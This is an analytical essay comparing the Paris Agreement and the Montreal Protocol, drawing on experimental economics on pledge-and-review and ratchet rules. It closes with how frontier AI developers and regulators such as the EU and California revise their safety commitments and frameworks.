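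The case for giving Paris little credit is that solar power was getting cheaper before 2015 and later growth was not planned in the pledges. Germany had subsidised solar power on a large scale since 2000, China had built up its panel industry over the following decade, and panel prices had fallen by around 80 per cent in the six years before the Paris conference. Solar and wind have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

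The pledges have often trailed what countries were already doing. China promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 and reached that level in 2024. India promised that half its generating capacity would not depend on fossil fuels by 2030 and met that target in 2025. A target met five or six years early probably did little to drive the last part of the growth. The UNFCCC notes that countries' announced domestic projects and targets, in areas such as renewable energy, significantly exceed their combined pledges.

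Domestic politics can also explain some of the decisions around 2020. The EU raised its target after green parties did well in the 2019 European elections. The United States raised its own because voters had elected a new president, and his successor abandoned the new target.

UNEP notes that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago, so some of the fall since 2015 is a correction to forecasts that assumed too much coal. It is hard to tell how much of that correction is due to policy, because forecasters may have overestimated coal use by not expecting governments to act.

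Nobody can observe a world without the Paris Agreement, so any percentage split between these causes would be a guess. Cheap clean energy and national policy together probably explain most of the fall in projected warming. The agreement probably contributed too, mainly through its early years, when nearly every government had to produce a target, and then through the burst of stronger targets around 2020.

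The evidence is much weaker that the cycle has produced the repeated tightening it was designed for. Between 2021 and 2026, governments went through a special request for stronger targets, a full stocktake and a new round of pledges. UNEP projected 2.8°C of warming under current policies at both the start and the end of that period. Inger Andersen, UNEP's head, said in 2025 that countries had had three chances to deliver on Paris and had missed the target each time.

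In 2025, before many of the 2035 pledges had arrived, Climate Action Tracker projected 2.6°C of warming if governments met all their 2030 and 2035 targets. Its projection a year later was the same. Most of the 2035 pledges are less than two years old, and supporters can fairly say that governments need time to turn them into laws and power stations, but that time will not make the targets themselves tougher.

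## Why the ozone limits tightened further than the climate pledges

Within five years of signing the Montreal Protocol, governments had replaced its target of halving CFCs with a full phase-out. In the five years to 2026, new Paris pledges barely changed projected warming. One explanation is that ozone was an easier problem, which governments would have solved under almost any treaty. Another is that the protocol was better designed, because it pressured countries to join, paid poorer ones to comply and let the parties tighten the limits for everyone at once.

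In December 2019 a New York Times editorial argued that the tools that fixed the ozone hole could also fix climate change. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a reply on an environmental law blog, agreed that both problems tempt countries to free ride, benefiting from other countries' cuts without making their own. But it argued that the editorial missed the key differences between the two problems.

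### What the cuts were worth to one country

The United States may not have faced a free-rider problem on ozone. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) argues that the country would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. The table gives the estimates behind this argument, in billions of dollars. The ozone figures come from the EPA's 1988 analysis of the original 50% cut in CFCs, which the economist Scott Barrett discusses in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

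| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| Montreal, US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | $0.04 |
| Kyoto, US acts alone | About 0 | 325 | About $0 |

Most of the ozone benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the estimate depends heavily on the value analysts put on a life and how much they discount future deaths. Sunstein notes that US officials chose a relatively low discount rate. But even if the true benefit of acting alone were a tenth of the estimate, it would still be more than six times the cost.

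The Kyoto figures are more doubtful. Sunstein doesn't endorse them and argues only that US officials of both parties saw Kyoto as a bad deal. Other economists estimate much greater damage from climate change, and clean energy has since become far cheaper.

Global estimates also show the ozone treaty's benefits exceeding its costs, though by a smaller margin. A 1997 study for Environment Canada put the cost of the Montreal Protocol up to 2060 at $235 billion and its benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion. It did not put a price on the health benefits, which make up most of the EPA's total.

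A cost-benefit calculation can favour a decision without having caused it. A post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) accuses Sunstein of rewriting the history of ozone politics around an "imaginary" use of cost-benefit analysis. Britain's position is also hard to explain with Sunstein's theory. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) points out that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but supported limits on greenhouse gases. Yet Britain also stood to benefit from preventing skin cancer, and European companies could have made cheap early cuts by taking CFCs out of spray cans, as American companies had done in the 1970s. The interests of Britain's CFC industry probably explain its position better than national costs and benefits do.

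By the EPA's figures, the benefit to the United States was about $2.2 trillion larger if all parties complied than if it acted alone. So even if the country had good reason to start by itself, about three-fifths of the benefit depended on what others did.

### Producers with something else to sell

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. The patents on CFCs had expired and profit margins were thin. The substitutes were harder to make and sold for several times as much, so a large producer with a strong research department could profit from a ban. The limits also made the remaining CFCs scarcer and more expensive, and the US Congress taxed them from 1990, partly to capture the extra profit.

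Oil and coal companies, by contrast, hold much of their wealth as fuel still in the ground. Some have invested in wind and solar power, but they have no special advantage in making solar panels.

Yet producers still had to develop the substitutes when governments signed the protocol in 1987. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), describes how producers searched for alternatives in the 1970s, when the US government was considering strict rules, and largely stopped around 1980, when it seemed to lose interest. DuPont resumed its research in 1986, as international talks revived, and told officials that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In early 1988, producers from several countries set up a joint programme to test the new chemicals for toxicity.

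Companies therefore produced the substitutes in large part because they expected regulation. Chemists already knew of the main candidates, but companies had little reason to build factories for a more expensive product while customers could still buy CFCs. The treaty helped make the problem easy to solve, which weakens the claim that it was easy from the start.

The prospect of regulation does not always produce a substitute. Farmers knew by 1995 that governments planned to phase out methyl bromide, but some still needed exemptions two decades later. Expected rules can persuade companies to finish developing a substitute that chemists already know how to make, but they are less reliable when nobody has a good candidate.

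### Whether countries would have cut anyway

If ozone cuts were in each country's own interest, some countries should have made them without being forced. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested this in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, using data on CFC emissions in the late 1980s. They found the cuts consistent with each country acting in its own best interest, given what the others were doing. In their related working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation in cuts.

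Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimated rather than collected, and that these estimates overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to UNEP. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time would have relied on the same estimates. That is a reasonable defence for explaining what governments thought they were doing, but not for measuring how far emissions fell.

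Other economists reached different conclusions. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation, and rejected the view that the treaty merely recorded what countries would have done anyway. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied which countries ratified the protocol and rejected free riding as an explanation.

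Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, their result covers only the early cuts, which were probably the cheapest. It doesn't show that countries would have gone from a 50% cut to a full phase-out on their own. Some of the early cuts also came while governments were negotiating the protocol or after they had signed it, so companies may have made them because they expected binding limits.

### Bans on trade with outsiders

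The protocol's Article 4 made it costly to stay out. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs or halons from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries either. They later banned imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1993 they decided that it was not feasible to extend the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent.

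Barrett argues that these bans stopped producers from moving to countries without limits and made joining more attractive as membership grew. Each new member increased the share of the world market that a country lost by staying out. The treaty could not enter into force until at least eleven countries, together responsible for two-thirds of 1986 consumption, had ratified it, so the bans covered a large part of the market from the start.

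The threat of a trade ban was credible because it would cost the members little to carry out. CFCs were a tiny share of world trade, and the members' own producers were happy to lose foreign competitors. A similar ban for carbon dioxide would have to cover nearly everything manufactured with fossil energy, and it would also hurt the countries imposing it. The European Union's carbon levy on imports such as steel and cement is a narrower version, but it is EU law and not part of the Paris Agreement.

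Linking trade to climate cooperation could also backfire. In laboratory games, Barrett and Dannenberg (*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, 2019) found that whether the link helped or hurt depended on how much players gained from cooperating on trade compared with cooperating on the other problem. Countries that already cooperate profitably on trade might lose that cooperation without gaining any on climate.

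The contribution of the Montreal Protocol's trade bans is hard to measure. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992, and historians often cite the bans as its reason. But 176 states have joined the Kigali Amendment on HFCs although its trade ban doesn't start until 2033, so most governments evidently did not need the threat of an immediate ban to join.

### The Multilateral Fund

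The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990 to help developing countries comply, for example by paying for a refrigerator factory to replace equipment designed for CFCs. A committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from developed countries approves the spending. According to CETESB (2014), the environmental agency of the Brazilian state of São Paulo, the fund reviews projects but does not carry them out, which helps it judge them impartially.

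The fund started work in January 1991. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, the protocol had 71 parties by that June, including 13 developing countries that had joined since the London meeting. The parties had agreed to expand the fund if large countries joined. China announced that it would join, and the parties raised the fund from $160 million to $200 million, according to a British government statement in Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament. India joined in 1992, and by that December the fund had reached $240 million, according to Hansard (1992).

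The timing suggests that money mattered more than trade bans to these two countries. The treaty had included the bans since 1987, but neither country had joined before the London deal, and both joined within two years of it. But the product bans were also approaching, so the two incentives probably reinforced each other.

The table shows the later budgets published by the Multilateral Fund and the amount the parties agreed for 2027 to 2029 at their November 2026 meeting.

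| Period | Budget (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 160, later 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 475.7 |
| 2003–2005 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 695 |

For nearly thirty years the budget stayed around $500 million per period while prices in the United States almost doubled, so its real value fell by nearly half. The budget then jumped as developing countries began to limit HFCs while still phasing out HCFCs.

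The latest budget is 28 per cent smaller than the one before. Of this, $360 million is new money and the other $335 million is left over from earlier contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Such a large carry-over suggests that slow spending was a bigger constraint in 2024 to 2026 than a shortage of funds. But if countries start carrying out their HFC plans faster, the next budget will have to rise again.

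IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023), from an institute that campaigns for faster cuts in HFCs, says that the protocol owes much of its success to the fund. If that is right, the success was cheap, since the fund's budgets from 1991 to 2026 total about $6.3 billion. For climate change, developed countries agreed in 2024 to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing ones by 2035. Donors could promise to cover all the agreed extra costs of replacing CFCs because those costs were small, but they could not do the same for a country's power stations, steelworks and vehicles.

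### Experts who knew the factories

Before 1987, governments struggled to find out how quickly industry could give up CFCs. Companies knew the most about the alternatives but had little reason to share that knowledge, since evidence that they could cut faster would have led to stricter rules. Parson argues that the first binding limits changed this. Companies that had to cut anyway wanted to know how others were doing it, and they sent their engineers to the protocol's technology panel.

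Electronics manufacturers, for example, had treated the solvent CFC-113 as almost indispensable for cleaning circuit boards. Within a few years they found they could clean the boards with water or other solvents, or solder them in a way that needed no cleaning. The panel's members helped spread these methods and reported to governments that deeper cuts were possible. The parties then tightened the limits, which gave companies a reason to look for further reductions.

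This feedback may be the most important part of the design explanation, because it accounts for the repeated tightening. Trade bans and money can bring countries into a treaty, but they don't help countries decide how strict the next limit should be. The Paris Agreement gets extensive scientific advice from the UN's climate panel, but it has no equivalent body whose findings lead to a binding limit on a particular industrial use.

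### Same treaty, different chemicals

The Montreal Protocol has applied much the same rules to several chemicals, so we can compare how a similar design worked on different problems. The parties tightened the limits on CFCs and halons quickly. They also brought forward the methyl bromide deadline but then had to exempt thousands of tonnes, and they have not yet tightened the HFC schedule. The parties could use the same adjustment procedure each time, but the results varied with how easily users could switch and how much governments stood to lose. This supports the explanation that the ozone limits tightened further because the problem was easier.

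Two treaties with different designs have covered HFCs, so their results can be compared. The Kyoto Protocol included HFCs among the greenhouse gases that industrialised countries had to cut, but those countries could meet their targets by cutting other gases instead, and China and India had no targets. Under the Montreal Protocol, China and India both accepted dated limits on HFCs, with financial help and more time than industrialised countries had. The Montreal Protocol's design clearly mattered, and part of its advantage was that negotiators could deal with one family of chemicals separately from the rest of the economy.

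If governments had handled CFCs with Paris-style pledges, the United States and the thirteen countries that promised in 1990 to stop by 1997 would probably have cut deeply anyway. China and India would have had less reason to follow without the Montreal Protocol's fund and trade rules. If the Paris parties had the power to adjust everyone's carbon limits, they would probably seldom use it, since they could not even agree on a cover text in Antalya. The nature of the problem seems to explain most of the difference in how far governments were willing to go, while the Protocol's design explains why nearly every country went along and why each new limit became binding in months instead of decades.

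### Laboratory tests of pledge and review

Economists use public goods games to test how different rules affect cooperation, since they can't rerun the Paris Agreement. In these games, small groups play for real money, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to give to a common pot. Giving helps the group more than it costs the giver, but each player earns more by keeping the money and letting others give.

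Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, put 195 German students into groups of five. Each student had five cheap chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen expensive chips worth €1 each. Each chip a student contributed to the group's pot paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20, representing a climate catastrophe. Each chip above 50 lowered the chance of this loss by two percentage points.

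Giving one more expensive chip above that threshold cost a student €1 but brought that student only €0.45, from €0.05 in the pot and 2 per cent of €20. The five students together gained €2.25 from that chip. Each would go home with €24 if they all gave everything and €14.50 if they all gave nothing.

The students voted on a group target, then announced individual pledges, then gave their chips in two stages. In some groups they also graded one another on the 1-to-6 scale used in German schools. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

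On average, pledges fell short of the targets and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Grading in a final review worked best, with average contributions 19 per cent higher than without a review and an average chance of catastrophe of 62 per cent instead of 84 per cent. But the difference in contributions was not quite statistically significant, and earlier reviews had no significant effect on contributions.

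A few free riders greatly reduced their groups' contributions. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.7 members who gave very little in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the eleven groups that gave at least 75. Other members saw this and cut their own contributions in the second stage.

The review in this game was stronger than the Paris Agreement's in one way, because the students could see exactly what the others had given and grade them on it, whereas the Paris reviewers can't judge whether a country's pledge is ambitious enough. But governments face pressure from voters, journalists and courts, which the students did not.

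### Do people start low when they cannot go back?

*The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) tested whether a rule like the Paris progression requirement makes people hold back at the start. The experiment put 340 students in groups of four. In each of five periods, every student received 100 units and chose how many to give. An individual student earned the most by giving 15, but the group as a whole earned the most if everyone gave 90. Over the five periods, each student would earn 947.5 units if everyone gave 15 and 1,510 if everyone gave 90.

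Some groups could change their contributions freely. In others, students could never give less than in the previous period, or had to give more each time. The table shows how far the groups moved from the selfish level (0 per cent) towards the best level (100 per cent).

| Rule | First period | Last period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| No lowering | 11% | 32% | 22% |
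| Must increase | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Contributions rose under both ratchets, but they started so low that the groups gave about 30 per cent less in total. Students who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cut back more in the next if a ratchet applied. Gallier and Sturm conclude that students feared others would exploit them.

A later experiment found the same low start but no significantly lower total. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, gave 368 participants a simpler game, also in groups of four. With one decision per round, those under a ratchet gave 21 of their 100 units in the first round, compared with 46 for those without one. By the fifth round, those under a ratchet gave more, 36 units compared with 11. The averages over all five rounds, 29 with the ratchet and 32 without, were not significantly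 different.

Splitting each round into five smaller decisions had a much bigger effect, raising average contributions to almost 60 units with or without the ratchet. People could give a little, see whether others did the same and then give more. This is an argument for shorter pledge cycles, although governments can't change their energy policies as quickly as students in an experiment can change their contributions.

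In two older experiments that Gallier and Sturm discuss, a rule against lowering pledges increased giving. Players in those games could watch one another and raise their pledges continuously before the pledges became final. A ratchet seems to work better when people can raise their pledges together in small steps than when they have to make a large commitment and wait.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Japan once set a future efficiency standard for televisions at the level of the best model sold in a base year. Gallier and Sturm cite research showing that manufacturers responded by holding back efficiency improvements so they could keep selling less efficient sets for longer.

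### A worked example

The payoffs from the 2024 game show why a cautious country would start by giving little. Four countries each have 100 units in each of five rounds. For every unit a country gives, all four countries, including the giver, receive half a unit, so a country that gives alone loses half a unit for each unit it gives. If all four give 60, each ends the round with 160 units instead of 100.

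Suppose one country can either give 60 at once, or give 10 and move to 60 only if the others match it. The table shows its gain or loss over five rounds compared with nobody giving anything. Without a ratchet, the country stops giving after one round if the others give nothing.

| Opening contribution | Others match it | Others give nothing, no ratchet | Others give nothing, ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
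| 60 | +300 | −30 | −150 |
| 10, then 60 | +250 | −5 | −25 |

A country that starts high gains an extra 50 if the others cooperate. Without a ratchet, it risks losing an extra 25 if they don't, so starting high is the better choice if the country thinks the chance that they will match it is more than one in three. With a ratchet, it risks losing an extra 125, and that chance would need to be more than 71 per cent.

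If the country could leave after two rounds, it would need to be only 50 per cent sure. The Paris Agreement is closer to this case, because a government can withdraw, or miss its target without necessarily breaking the law. The incentive to start low is therefore probably weaker under the Paris Agreement than in the laboratory. It could still partly explain why China and India met some of their targets years early, although the falling price of solar power is at least as good an explanation.

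### A minimum that binds everyone

A country risks less by starting with a high contribution if it knows the others must contribute too. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) added such a guarantee to the earlier game. Before the first period, each of the four players proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal applied to the whole group, so nobody had to give more than they had offered. Proposing a high minimum carried no risk, because it would apply only if all the others had proposed at least as much.

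Groups under a ratchet achieved 49 per cent of the possible improvement when the minimum was binding, compared with 25 per cent with a ratchet alone. They also did somewhat better than groups with no ratchet, though the evidence for this is weaker. Cooperation rose from 42 per cent in the first game to 55 per cent in the fifth.

A minimum contribution that players could ignore had no significant effect overall. Cooperation reached 49 per cent in the first game but had fallen by 18 percentage points by the last. Once some players gave less than the agreed minimum, those who had been cooperating gave less too.

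The Montreal Protocol arguably already has a binding minimum, which Alt and colleagues think would be hard to introduce among sovereign states. A government that accepts a deep cut through an adjustment knows that its competitors have accepted one too, even if developing countries have later dates. Because the parties avoid voting, the limit tends to be the strictest one that nobody will block, like the lowest proposal in the game. The Glasgow request for stronger 2030 targets was closer to the game's non-binding minimum, and most governments ignored it.

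### From students to governments

These experiments isolate the effect of a rule well because the researchers assigned players to different rules at random. The large differences in how players started were therefore caused by the rules, not by the kind of people in each group. Real treaties have no such random assignment. The results also count against the assumption that a ratchet must increase cooperation simply because contributions can't fall.

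These experiments are much less useful for predicting how large the effect would be among states. The players were mostly students who earned roughly €10 to €15 in about an hour. In the ratchet games, they were anonymous, had identical resources and could not leave, and software enforced the rules. Governments differ widely in wealth and emissions, negotiate for years, and answer to voters and industries at home. They also deal with one another on trade and security, so a government that free rides on climate may face consequences in those areas.

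The games also fix the cost of contributing in advance. With CFCs, early limits led companies to develop substitutes that made later limits cheaper, and the growing market for solar panels has also lowered the cost of cutting emissions. If a strong first step makes everyone's next step cheaper, governments have one more reason than the students did to start with a large contribution.

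## How AI safety commitments are revised today

In the laboratory games, software stopped players from lowering their contributions, but an AI developer can usually lower its safety commitments because most of them are voluntary policies that the company wrote itself. The main exceptions in late 2026 are in the European Union and a few US states, where legislators have put some duties into law.

### The Seoul commitments

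At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made voluntary promises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The British and South Korean governments announced the promises, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

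The companies may change how they meet these promises as the science develops, as long as they explain the change publicly. They don't have to review their frameworks by any particular date, and nothing stops them from adopting weaker ones. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but this didn't make the commitments any stricter.

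There was already reason to doubt such promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's safety institute pre-release access.

### Anthropic's policy through nine versions

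Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy used if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The May 2025 version (Anthropic, 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

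Duties under such a policy become stricter as models improve, unless the developer edits the policy first. Anthropic has edited its own policy eight times. The table sorts the main changes, based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the version history on its website. The last row compares the July 2026 text with version 3.0.

| Version | Stricter | Looser | Reworded, or direction unclear |
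|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Testing interval doubled to "six months"; threshold for self-copying models became a "checkpoint" | Safeguards became "more outcome-focused" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
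| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Security standard no longer covers "sophisticated insiders" | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports "every 3-6 months"; public roadmap of safety goals | Anthropic "cannot commit" to the strongest safeguards "unilaterally" | – |
| 3.1, April 2026 | – | – | "Clearer definition" of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – | – |
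| 3.3, May 2026 | – | – | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised |
| 3.4, July 2026 | – | Full risk reports go to "at least 200" staff, where version 3.0 included all with regular clearance; "separate internal reviewers" no longer required | All staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted report |

Each of the first four revisions to Anthropic's safety commitments loosened at least one duty. Until 2025, Anthropic also added capability thresholds that could have required it to hold a model back. The stricter rules it added in 2026 mostly concern reporting and oversight.

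Some changes are hard to classify. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the AI research threshold applied to a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the overall rate of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specifies the overall rate of progress, and Anthropic says this did not significantly change the policy. But researchers could become twice as productive without progress becoming twice as fast, since progress also depends on computing power. A reader who had assumed the threshold referred to productivity would now expect the safeguards to apply later.

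Under the current version, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes. The Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's directors, but the Trust cannot veto them. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log what changed, but it has no deadline for reviewing the policy and no rule against weakening it.

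### Why Anthropic loosened its promises

Anthropic justified some of the earlier changes with new evidence. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first set, did not require stronger safeguards. It excluded insiders from the security standard because it thought the main biological danger came from many users bypassing a model's safeguards, more than from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but Anthropic made the exclusion in the same month it first applied the standard to a model.

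Other rules had proved hard to follow. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Although doubling a deadline after missing it invites suspicion, the delay did little harm, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic published it.

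Anthropic justified the February 2026 rewrite differently, on the grounds that rivals might not reciprocate. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, so it was loosening its promise in anticipation.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had moved slowly, and one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. The post cites a report by RAND, a research institute,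 which called the top standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

Critics objected mainly to the change to Anthropic's promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research group GovAI, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures fell behind. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. The critic therefore considered the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a "massive" change.

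Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily come to see the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

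Karnofsky is right about the text, but his concession supports the critics' main complaint. A promise to hold a model back is useful to outsiders only if they can rely on the company to keep it even when doing so hurts its business. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered dropping such promises openly more honest than quietly breaking them later.

### What replaced the promise to pause

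The new policy commits Anthropic to delay a model in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too.

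Anthropic decides for itself whether either condition applies, and admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell. The second commitment also stops applying if even one competitor has weak safeguards.

The roadmap has a rule that resembles the Paris Agreement's progression requirement. Anthropic "will strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. It has met some of its goals. By April 2026 it had launched research projects on unusually strong security and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed another goal in October, almost three months early. That goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that works at least as well as everyone in its public reward programme combined.

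These results suggest that nonbinding public goals can influence a company. But Anthropic chose the goals and judged whether it had met them, so early success could also mean that a goal was too easy. This is somewhat less likely for the jailbreak goal, because the company had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of reaching it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies later made some of their commitments depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the reduction publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe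 harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version notes that the company's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

The two companies also moved in opposite directions on the same danger. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Both companies were looking at broadly the same science, so evidence alone probably does not determine how a developer revises its framework.

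### Restraint outside the written policy

Anthropic's most visible restraint in 2026 fell outside its framework. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on legislation and on steps the company was taking on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

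The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Parekh (2026) reports in the industry newsletter *AI* that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the delay in pre-training is at least six weeks, which Amodei considers "very substantial".

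Two days after the essay appeared, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current. So the company can presumably end the delay, the waiting period and the pause on releases without the Board vote needed to change the policy. These measures show that a developer may do more than its written policy requires, but they give competitors little assurance about what it will do next year.

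### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, developers could match a 10²⁵-calculation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations, far below the threshold.

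The act therefore lets the threshold change without a new law. The formal power to change it belongs to the European Commission, although *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes this as a task for the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission must consult experts from the member states and then adopt a delegated act, which fills in or updates details of an EU law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. It then binds every developer that sells in the EU, whether or not the developer agrees.

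The Commission's power to change the threshold is the closest existing parallel to an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. But the Commission has to act only when a change is necessary to keep up with the technology, and no particular report or date forces it to decide. It can raise the threshold as well as lower it, which would release some models from the extra duties. It can also tighten the rules by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

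The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The first general evaluation of the act is due only in August 2029, with another every four years after that. The Commission can propose changes to the main duties, but the European Parliament and the member states have to pass them.

The European Parliament and the Council must also approve any postponement of dates written into the EU AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to sixteen months. Those rules are separate from the duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The proposal still shows that a schedule set in law can be delayed before it has fully taken effect.

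Developers can show that they meet their duties under the act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework and reassess it at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. The AI Office is responsible for encouraging updates to the code as technical standards emerge. A developer can refuse to sign a revised code, but would then have to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

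### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a significant change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

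The law lets a company weaken its framework if it explains why. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking a promise in its framework, but the company can avoid the fine by changing the promise first. This gives developers a reason to promise less at the start, much like the players in the ratchet experiments.

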